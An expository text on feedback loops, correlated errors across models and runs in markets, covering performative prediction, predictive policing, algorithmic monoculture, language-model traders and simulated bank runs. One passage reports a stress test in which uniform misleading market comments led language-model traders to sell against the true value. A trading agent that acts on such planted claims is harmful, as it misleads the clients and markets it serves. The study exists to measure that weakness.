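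Regret doesn't measure the amplification itself, because it is calculated relative to a stable model that already includes the amplification. A chain that forecasts 183 has zero regret.

A larger outside share α lowers the loop gain but exposes the model more to outside shocks. Lee and Zrnic tested this in a simulation based on credit records, using a formula in place of borrowers' real responses to the model. When they redrew the outside component at random every round, regret was lower when α shrank faster. When they held the outside component fixed, the order reversed, and regret was lowest at α = 1. After a lockdown begins, a large α could first increase the damage from the sudden change, then help retraining settle if people settle into new habits.

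### Outcomes the system never sees

The chain sees all of its sales, but a lender learns only whether its borrowers repay, not whether the applicants it refused would have done so. Similarly, a bank that automatically blocks suspicious payments may never find out which were legitimate.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem for software that sends patrols to areas with many recorded crimes. In their simplest model, a city has two areas and one officer. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Each day, the officer patrols the area that matches the colour of a ball picked at random. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

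If the officer would discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. In a simplified version without chance, the police start with an equal split and then divide each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's discoveries. The first month's discoveries are in the ratio 10 to 11, so in the second month B gets 1.1 times as many patrols as A and has 1.21 times as many discoveries. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% a month, so B gets 91% of patrols after two years and 99% after four. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a random split whose probabilities depend only on the balls it started with. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

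Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the first area, but in the simulation all of them ended up there. Adding resident-reported crimes with equal weight reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

They also propose correcting the records by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to the patrols an area receives. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. Two areas with equal crime then contribute equally to the records. With this change, the simulated urns approached the correct shares. The correction assumes that the police discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise. This work is theory and simulation,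 so it shows how such a loop can arise but not how often it has arisen in real cities.

A temporary shock can have a permanent effect when a system observes outcomes only for the people it approves. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 80%. During a lockdown, the repayment rate among restaurant workers falls from 95% to 70%. The lender retrains its model on loans from that period, estimates 70% and stops lending to restaurant workers. A year later they would again repay 95% of the time, but the lender has no new loans to learn this from, and retraining on the old ones gives 70% every time. If the lender instead wrongly estimates 95%, it makes the loans, sees the defaults and corrects the estimate when it retrains.

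The lender has no recent loans to restaurant workers, so reweighting cannot help. It could approve some of their applications at random, say 20 a month. At a repayment rate of 70%, about six of the 20 would default, and at 95% only one would. The lender would have to wait for the outcomes, but it would eventually learn that the restaurant workers had recovered.

### Several learners on one population

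*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies n learners that forecast the same outcome and all influence it. The influence is negative, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be fast and the drivers it sends there slow it down. The collective influence L is the sum of the learners' individual influences λ. The learners adjust their models in steps instead of retraining fully, with the step size set by a learning rate η.

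For any given influences, the learners converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, under some technical conditions. But for any fixed, shared learning rate, chaos is possible once L is large enough. Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate, so a tiny error in the starting point eventually spoils any forecast of the path.

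In their numerical example, each learner divides a total weight of 1 between two inputs, and the stable weight on the first input is 0.7. Working out their formula near that point gives a loop gain of

κ = 1 − 4.2η(1 + L).

When η = 0.05 and each learner has an influence of 1, eight learners have a gain of −0.89, so their swings die out. With nine, the gain is −1.10 and small deviations grow. At L = 14, where Piliouras and Yu found chaos, a starting weight of 0.20 becomes 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47 over the next five rounds. Their simulation stayed irregular when the learners had only noisy estimates of the data.

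The proof of chaos assumes that all learners start with the same model and learn at the same rate, so their models change identically. It also requires L to grow. Investment funds that bring new money into a market would raise L, but funds that divide the same money among more managers might not. The proof shows that chaos can occur in a simple system of this kind, but does not estimate how likely it is in a real market.

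Smaller steps work in this model because its feedback is negative. If a full retraining has a gain of −1.2, moving only halfway to the new model changes the gain to 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.1, and the swings disappear almost at once. For the chain with a gain of 1.25, moving halfway gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.125, so the forecast still diverges, but more slowly. Updating more cautiously can't stabilize any reinforcing loop whose gain is above 1.

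A firm may also underestimate the danger by measuring only its own influence. Suppose ten chains retrain on the same customers, and each pack that one chain adds to its forecast raises every chain's average sales by 0.12 packs. A chain that changes its forecast alone measures a gain of 0.12 and concludes that the loop is harmless. If all ten add one pack to their forecasts, the gain is 1.2. In Lee and Zrnic's mixture, the chain testing alone would count the other nine as part of the outside world.

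### Abrupt responses and missing measurements

The convergence results assume that a small change in the model causes a small change in behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample that can be applied to a navigation app. Every driver avoids a road if the app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, which keeps the road clear, and otherwise every driver takes it and it jams. A model retrained each day on the previous day's data alternates between predicting 100% and 0%, and no stable prediction exists. The prediction with the lowest performative risk is 50% every day. People in a panic may respond in a similar way, doing nothing until some visible number crosses a threshold and then all acting at once, in which case no finite ε describes their response.

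The results also require the loss to curve upwards everywhere by at least μ, which is generally not the case when training neural networks. Perdomo and colleagues show that the curvature matters even when people hardly respond. In their example, the loss is a straight line, and retraining jumps between the two most extreme models however small ε is. Lee and Zrnic describe their assumptions about the loss and the population's response as "fairly restrictive".

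A further assumption is that the population settles before the next retraining and has no memory of earlier models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), reports that settling can take hours for traffic and years for loan applicants. It also describes a variant in which the new distribution depends on both the previous one and the model. This variant fits stocking up in a lockdown better, because a household with full cupboards will ignore a "nearly sold out" label that would have sent it to the shop a week earlier.

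Even where the assumptions hold, applying the condition requires knowing ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording how people responded. Such a map would cover only the models tried, would be tied to one model design, and could be expensive or unethical to collect. Researchers therefore usually specify the response themselves. In their credit experiments, Lee and Zrnic draw borrowers' features from a normal distribution fitted to 1,500 real records and set the strength of the borrowers' response to a constant 0.1. The theory identifies what determines whether retraining settles, but there is little evidence on whether κ for a typical lender or retailer is nearer 0.1 or 0.9.

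A firm could estimate its own sensitivity by using two models at once, each on half of its population, a design that Lee and Zrnic propose for finding optimal models. The chain could raise the forecast by 10 packs in half of its display shops and lower it by 10 in the rest. If the two groups' sales then differed by 16 packs, ε would be 16/20 = 0.8. But this estimate would describe customers in an ordinary week. If a shortage made them two and a half times as responsive, ε would rise to 2 and κ would rise from 0.4 to 1, the level at which retraining no longer settles.

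## Why separate systems react in the same way

The fifty shops in the opening example never coordinated their orders, yet on the same night each ordered five times its usual amount. Correlated response is the tendency of separate systems to act the same way at the same time. It has three main causes:

- Shared data. The systems read the same inputs, so an error or a gap in those inputs reaches all of them. During the Skirball fire, none of the navigation apps had received the borders of the evacuation zone.
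- Shared models. The systems use one predictive model, or several that make the same mistakes because their developers trained them in similar ways. Two lenders that buy credit scores from one vendor will tend to refuse the same applicants.
- Shared rules. The systems turn inputs into actions by the same procedure. Each shop's software projected two days of sales over a whole week.

The remedy depends on the cause. A lender that uses a faulty credit score can switch vendors, but this won't help if the new vendor buys its data from the same credit bureau and the bureau has recorded payment holidays as missed payments. Better data would not have helped the shops, because their sales figures were accurate.

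### Counting independent decision-makers

Suppose N systems each make an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two systems' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As more systems join, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² does not depend on N, so adding systems cannot reduce the total below ρσ².

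The effective number of independent decision-makers is the number of fully independent systems whose average would vary just as much. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the variance above gives

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

| Systems | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |
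| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

With ρ = 0.5, a million systems count as two independent ones. The 10,000 customers described earlier, whose purchases had a correlation of 0.01, count as 99 independent customers, which is why the typical error in their total was ten times as large as it would be for 10,000 independent customers.

The formula should use the systems' errors rather than their actions, because agreement is harmless when the systems are right. If every navigation app directs drivers away from a closed road, the apps' actions are perfectly correlated, but nobody is worse off.

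A correlation measured in calm periods can be much too low for a crisis. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide the variance into a part shared by systems built on the same family of models, a part shared by all systems in the same environment, and a part specific to each system. If, to use invented numbers, these parts are 2, 1 and 7, two systems from the same family have a correlation of (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3, and two from different families have a correlation of 1/10 = 0.1. If a lockdown then raises the environmental part from 1 to 11, the total becomes 20 and the correlations rise to 13/20 = 0.65 and 11/20 = 0.55. A large population in which every system used a different family of models would go, without any change in software, from the equivalent of ten independent decision-makers to fewer than two.

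### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Critics usually worry that the algorithm will fail everywhere at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that monoculture can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

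In their model, two firms each hire one person. Suppose, for example, that three applicants are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The firms cannot see these values, so they rely on imperfect rankings. They hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can make its own ranking, which puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, or buy one that does so 60% of the time but is identical for every buyer. (These percentages come from the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. Each wrongly ordered pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and by 0.46 for the shared one.) The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

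| The firm's choice | If the other firm makes its own ranking | If the other firm buys the shared one |
|---|---|---|
| Make its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Buy the shared ranking | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better by buying the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore buy it and get 61.8 on average, when they would have had 62.1 if neither had bought it. With a shared ranking, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, so any mistakes in the list affect both firms. With its own ranking, it might spot a good applicant whom the other firm had missed. The best applicant ends up without a job 12.7% of the time when both firms share a ranking and 11.6% of the time when neither does.

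Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions, for any level of accuracy in the private rankings, there is a more accurate shared ranking that has this effect. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm does better when the firm hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other standard models do not, including the Plackett–Luce model, in which sharing a ranking makes no difference.

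The losses are generally small. In the example the loss is about 0.5%, and it disappears once the shared ranking puts the best applicant first more than 60.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with three firms where average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and another with a loss of about 4%. They also construct cases where the total value of the hires turns negative, but these require applicants who cost more than they produce.

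Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the comparison assumes errors would be independent without the shared algorithm. Human recruiters make correlated errors too, such as overrating attractive applicants. They also cite a result that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best achievable outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. A shared algorithm can also combine all the information that separate ones would have used. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, a shared average of all the firms' estimates produced better hires than separate estimates did, and both did better than a single shared estimate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare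 in the hiring market it analyses.

These reassuring results do not readily apply to cascades. In the hiring models, once a firm hires an applicant, the next firm has to choose someone else. But a thousand trading programs can all sell the same stock in the same minute, and each sale lowers the price for the rest.

Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by another objection, that monoculture can reduce exploration. The lender in the previous section stopped lending to restaurant workers and so never learned that they had recovered. If other lenders use different models, one of them may keep lending to these workers and find out, but none will if they all use the same model.

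### Language models that make the same mistakes

The language models behind AI agents from different companies often fail in the same way, so the agents' judgements may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

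Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to rank real résumés for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models is presumably correct, since an applicant with no relevant experience should rank low everywhere, so the gap between 0.3% and 20% overstates the effect of shared errors.

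Correlated errors also limit what a firm can gain by consulting several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Averaging worked well in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations because they drew each firm's errors independently.

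There is much less evidence that these shared errors affect real decisions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three would count as 1.2 independent forecasters. This correlation probably overstates how much bias the models share, because it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who say 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no bias.

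Spiro then checked whether the models had influenced people's forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the right answer could account for all of that shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size, and Metaculus users are more accurate than the models, so they have little reason to copy the models. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who rely on a chatbot because its answers are better informed than their own.

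### Traders built on language models

In September 2026, Ross and colleagues tested whether correlated behaviour carries over to trading. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

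Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals, with capability measured by general tests unrelated to trading. A pair's average capability and whether its models shared a provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the capability measure. The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021. Averaging the residuals of more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, which implies that the correlation between models was about 0.48 and that even a large group of them was equivalent to only about two independent models.

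The evidence for the trend is weaker than 21 separate observations would provide, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them. The residual also includes sensible reactions. If two models both buy because analysts are optimistic, their residuals are correlated even though neither has made a mistake. A higher correlation raises the floor ρσ² only if σ² does not fall enough to compensate. If better models raised ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 but halved σ², the floor would fall by a sixth.

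Ross and colleagues found that coming from the same company had no significant effect, and conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlation. But they tested at most two models from each of four companies, so only about three of their 21 pairs can have come from the same company. In Kim and colleagues' much larger samples, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points in one set and 2 in the other. Both findings suggest that changing companies helps less than one might expect, though Kim and colleagues' figures suggest it helps a little.

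Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for a single asset, with other traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market used one of three models, and the traders received a signal of the asset's fair value. The price followed the true value more closely when models made up a larger share of the traders. Correlated behaviour helped here because all the models were correcting the same gap between the price and the true value.

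In another experiment, every trader also received eight market comments each round. When the comments were mixed and generic, the price still followed the true value better than with random traders alone. When all eight claimed that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower estimate, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. After the true value jumped to 120, traders should have bought at any price near 100, but many sold because the misleading comments implied a value below 100. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were generic, compared with only 42% to 68% of orders, depending on the model, when they were misleading.

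This test was about as severe as it could be. Every trader saw the same false claims in every round, the only source contradicting them was the signal they were meant to discredit, and any trader who followed the instructions would have sold. The test shows how much damage a shared false belief can do once a model accepts it, but not how often real trading agents would all receive the same false claim. Because each market contained only one model, it also does not show whether a mix of models would have done better.

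### Shared views and shared risk rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, preprint, October 2026) separates the effects of shared models from those of shared rules in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' savings. The market has 20 shares, with price movements resampled from 33 years of real data. The agents are simple programs that imitate the correlations measured in language models. Each agent's view of a share combines a part common to all model providers, a part common to clients of one provider, and a part specific to the client.

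Two clients' views have an average correlation of

ρ = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H].

Here h is the client-specific share of the variance, c is the correlation between providers, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. Kohli sets h to 0.4 and takes c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. With one provider holding 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, H is 0.66. This gives ρ = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49, so any number of clients counts as about two independent investors. If the clients were spread evenly across very many providers, H would approach 0, but the effective number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5.

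In the simulation, this concentration did not cause large market-wide falls. Kohli measures tail selling, which is the size of agent-driven fall in the whole market over five days that is exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. Tail selling was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market, and it did not increase as providers became more concentrated. Most views favour one share over another, so an agent acting on them sells one and buys the other. Stronger views caused larger swings in individual shares but left market-wide selling about the same.

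Market-wide selling came mainly from the agents' risk rules. Half the agents had a volatility target, which reduces a client's holdings when prices become more volatile:

fraction of normal holdings to keep = target volatility / estimated volatility, up to a maximum of 1.

If a client's volatility target is 12% a year and the agent's estimate rises to 18%, the agent keeps two thirds of the shares and sells the rest. All the agents estimate volatility from the same prices by the same method, so their estimates reach the clients' targets at nearly the same time. A smaller group of agents halved a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Such rules make sense for each client, as did the portfolio-insurance formulas that led investors to sell during the crash of October 1987.

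Timing also mattered. Kohli compared the agents, which checked risk daily and traded immediately, with an older kind of automated adviser that made the same assessments but reviewed its clients once a month on staggered dates. Tail selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times larger with the agents.

Kohli then changed one feature at a time and reran the simulation with the same price shocks and clients.

| Change | Effect on tail selling |
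|---|---|
| Ten equal providers in place of a dominant one | +0.2% |
| Client-specific share of views raised from 40% to 80% | +6% |
| Heavy random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Large trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the agents' combined trading on busy days | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, trading limit and varied settings together | −63% |

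Adding providers had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The combination at the bottom had no measurable cost to clients, and it reduced tail selling by 59% to 70% in all 14 variations of the model's assumptions. The best remedy depended on the rule the agents followed. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced tail selling by 65%, while spreading trades reduced it by only 19%. When every agent cut holdings after losses, spreading trades reduced it by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect.

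Using several providers protected against the failure of one. When Kohli made one provider's views falsely pessimistic for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false signal, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how clients were divided among them.

### A fragility index

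Kohli also proposes an index that a regulator could calculate without seeing any client's account:

fragility = Y × σ × √q / (1 − κ).

Y measures how strongly trading moves prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the typical daily swing in the agents' combined net trading, as a share of all trading. The loop gain κ is the strength of the agents' effect on prices multiplied by the strength of price movements' effect on their trading.

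To test the index, Kohli created 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen features, calculated the index in the first half of each and used it to predict tail selling in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80. The index had an R² of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agents' share of the market had an R² of 0.23, the correlation of their views 0.12, and provider concentration −0.01.

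The index scored 0.56 with or without the division by 1 − κ, so including the loop gain did not improve the score in these economies, where the gain was usually small. The index also had an advantage in this test, because Kohli derived its formula from the same model of price movements that generated the 240 economies. It could score much lower in a real market that works differently.

### Comparing the two simulations

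Kohli agrees with Ross and colleagues that correlation sets a floor that adding decision-makers cannot remove, and that false information reaching every model is harmful no matter which companies supply the models. Both also arrive at an effective number of about two, but Kohli's calculation uses Ross and colleagues' correlation, so it does not independently confirm their result.

Ross and colleagues consider the correlation between models' actions a central determinant of the risk of market-wide trouble, while Kohli finds that the main cause is synchronised risk rules. Much of this difference probably comes from the markets they simulate. Ross and colleagues' market has only one asset, so any shared view moves the whole market because traders have nothing else to buy. In Kohli's market of 20 shares, views about individual companies mostly lead traders to move money between shares. Ross and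 colleagues' traders also have no volatility targets or loss limits, so their experiment could not have identified such rules as a cause.

Kohli's result for providers therefore depends on what the shared views are about. If language models all concluded during a panic that clients should leave the stock market, this would cause market-wide selling even without any risk rule. Something similar happened in the simulation, where a false pessimistic signal sent to every provider lowered the whole market. If models often reach such conclusions in a crisis, varying the risk rules would be a poor defence. Using more providers would help only if their models disagreed about whether to leave.

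Neither simulation can show how large these effects are in real deployments, because the results depend on how many agents trade, which rules they follow and who buys when they sell. Kohli assumed the agents' share of the market. The model also leaves out investors who would soften the fall by deliberately buying after a forced sale, and investors who would deepen it by selling ahead of one. Real firms would also change their software after the first bad week. The percentages in the table are best used to rank remedies within one model.

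Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Kohli shows that the effective number can be calculated from daily totals alone. Each platform divides every client's net trade by that client's usual trade size and reports only the sum. For a million clients, the combined sum would typically be about 1,000 in either direction if they were independent, and about 700,000 if the correlation between them were 0.5. A regulator could use these totals to measure how closely real agents move together on ordinary days, but would need to keep collecting them through a crisis to learn how much the correlation rises.

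## Runs: when leaving first is the safe choice

Separate systems can act alike even if they share no data, models or rules, because each one's best choice may depend on what the others do. Each driver who takes a road makes it less attractive to the next, but each bank withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave. Economists call the second pattern strategic complementarity, in which an action becomes more attractive relative to the alternative as more people take it. This pattern can bring down a sound bank even if nobody misjudges it.

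### A sound bank that fails

Ten depositors have 10 each in a bank, so the bank owes 100. It holds 20 in cash and 80 in loans, on which borrowers will repay 96 at maturity. Its assets will then be worth 116, more than enough to repay every depositor. But if the bank needs money sooner, it has to sell loans at 60% of their face value.

The first two withdrawals use up the cash. To pay the third, the bank must sell loans with a face value of 10/0.6 = 16.7, which would have repaid 20. From then on, each withdrawal reduces what the bank owes by 10 and what it will own by 20.

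| Withdrawals | Assets at maturity | Owed to those who stay | Each of them gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 96 | 80 | 10 |
| 3 | 76 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | 56 | 60 | 9.33 |
| 5 | 36 | 50 | 7.20 |
| 6 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The bank survives three withdrawals and fails at the fourth. The seventh depositor to leave gets only 8, and the last three get nothing.

Suppose leaving costs a depositor 0.5 in fees and trouble. If at most three others leave, staying pays 10 and leaving pays 9.5. If four or more others leave, leaving pays better. There are therefore two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing their choice alone. In one, all ten depositors expect the others to stay, so each is right to stay and gets 10. In the other, all ten expect the others to leave, so each is right to leave, although the bank can raise only 68 and they get 6.8 on average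 before fees. Everyone may know that the loans are good in this second case, and their forecasts of one another's behaviour are still correct because acting on them makes them true.

A depositor can be right to leave even while believing that the bank will probably survive, so a run does not require anyone to be sure that the others will leave. Suppose a depositor thinks that each of the other nine will leave with the same probability, independently of the rest. Leaving becomes the better choice once that probability exceeds about 30%. At 31%, there is still a 71% chance that three or fewer leave and the bank survives, but staying gains only 0.5 if the bank survives and can lose as much as 8 if it fails.

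Depositors may also react to withdrawals they see. Suppose a bank has ten depositors. One withdraws her money to buy a house, a second withdraws once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, until all ten have withdrawn. If the second depositor instead waits for two people to withdraw, the run ends after one withdrawal. A program that moves a company's cash out of its bank when withdrawals there reach a set level follows the same kind of rule, so a small change in one setting can determine whether a run continues.

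When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, according to a Federal Reserve review cited by Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. They write that each withdrawal was understandable, but that the rush accelerated the bank's asset sales and helped push it towards failure. People made those decisions, so the case shows how fast a run can already be without software agents.

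### Learning investors and reasoning investors

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, replaced the human investors in a standard model of runs with software. Fifty investors each hold one share in a mutual fund. Twenty of them never act. Each of the other thirty either redeems the share for 1 now or stays invested. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

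(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do.

Whatever the others do, redeeming is best below θ = 0.5 and staying is best above about 0.77. Between these values, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria, as in the ten-depositor bank, although everyone would be better off if all stayed. This middle range is wider when the fund is less liquid. If raising 1 requires selling assets worth 1.35 instead of 1.25, the range extends to 0.97.

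One type of investor used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. For each level of θ, the program keeps an estimate of what each action pays and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. It then updates the estimate for that action:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff.

At first it often acts at random to explore, but it does so less and less over 500,000 trials.

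The other type was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each of the thirty investors was a separate call to the model. All received the same prompt, which explained the payoffs and asked for one word, "redeem" or "stay". Each investor reasoned through a single decision and had no earlier trials to learn from.

When every investor knew θ exactly, both types behaved as the theory predicts outside the middle range. Within that range, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at θ = 0.56, the level at which an investor would switch if it expected each of the others to choose by coin toss. The language-model investors split, some redeeming and others staying.

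Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify the investors' written reasoning. At θ = 0.55, those who wrote that the others would stay also stayed. Those who expected the others to redeem, gave both choices equal odds or planned for the worst case all redeemed. Since the prompts were identical and the randomness setting was zero, Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between calls. The prompt gave the model no reason to prefer one belief about the others, so these differences were enough to decide between them. (A model's written reasoning may not be what actually produced its decision, so the beliefs are less certain than the split itself.)

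### Learning from rare losses

Anand and colleagues then added default risk. The fund now paid out in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who had stayed. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change their behaviour. The language-model investors hardly changed theirs, and at θ = 0.6, for example, they still calculated the break-even point as exactly 20 redemptions by others.

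The Q-learning investors redeemed far too often. They began to stay only when θ reached about 0.85, well above the level at which staying is best regardless of what others do. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. Each default multiplies the investor's estimate by 0.9, so five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in any given five trials is only 1 in 3,125, but an investor meets the same θ thousands of times. Once the estimate falls below 1, the investor redeems and can discover that staying pays more only through random trials, which become increasingly rare. The lender who stopped lending to restaurant workers fell into the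 same trap. Here the trap also spreads to other investors, because each redemption lowers the payoff for those who stay.

The size of the loss matters even if the average payoff does not change. When the fund paid 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, and correspondingly less in good times, the switching point fell by about 0.2. At θ = 0.8, the investors first learned to stay, as they should, and then drifted back towards redeeming. Slower learning only delayed this drift. The fastest learners turned first, while almost all of the slowest were still staying after 500,000 trials. A shorter test could therefore have passed investors that would later run.

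### Information and speed

In another version, each investor saw a private signal instead of θ, equal to θ plus a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction. This made the language-model investors more predictable. All thirty now wrote that the others would redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff, and they followed the same rule themselves. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals differed. The Q-learning investors again redeemed too often.

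*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a short account of these experiments by the same four economists, presents private signals as a possible remedy for the language models' lack of coordination. But coordination does not prevent runs. The theoretical cutoff is about 0.57, so between 0.5 and 0.57 most investors redeem even though all would gain by staying.

More accurate signals also make the change from calm to run more abrupt. If the largest possible error is η, the theory gives

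share redeeming = (cutoff − θ + η) / 2η

for θ within η of the cutoff. With η = 0.05, θ must fall by 0.10 to take redemptions from none to all. With η = 0.01, a fall of 0.02 is enough.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) make a similar argument, using a related model to study how AI affects financial crises. They conclude that AI investors may absorb small shocks, but that in a large one their speed, their skill at processing information and their reliance on the same data can make a crisis more likely, faster and more severe. Speed matters in the ten-depositor bank because only the first six to leave get their full 10. If some depositors use software that can withdraw within a second, the others have a reason to leave at a weaker sign of trouble or to get such software themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann's work is theoretical and includes no data on how much AI has changed real crises.

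### Language models as depositors

Fu and colleagues tested language models in FRAIL, a simulated bank run with twelve rounds. Fifteen depositors hold an average of 1 each in a bank. Anyone who withdraws gets the deposit back, and anyone who stays to the end gets the deposit plus 11.4% if the bank survives. In each round, the depositors learn how much others withdrew in the previous round. Each then reports a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation draws the decision at random using that probability.

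This bank is sturdier than the one with ten depositors. It gets 85% of face value when it sells assets early, and it becomes insolvent only after losing about 8.5 of its 15 deposits, or 57%. Even so, it failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%) when the depositors could not communicate. In the other three versions, they could promise to stay, and the simulation enforced the promises:

- Paid promises. The bank offers depositors extra money for staying, payable only if it survives.
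- Unpaid agreements. The bank asks depositors to promise without pay, and they can leave after giving one round's notice.
- Coalitions. Depositors form a group of their own, whose members can leave only after a notice period of several rounds.

The table shows how many of five runs the bank survived with each model.

| Model | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
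| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
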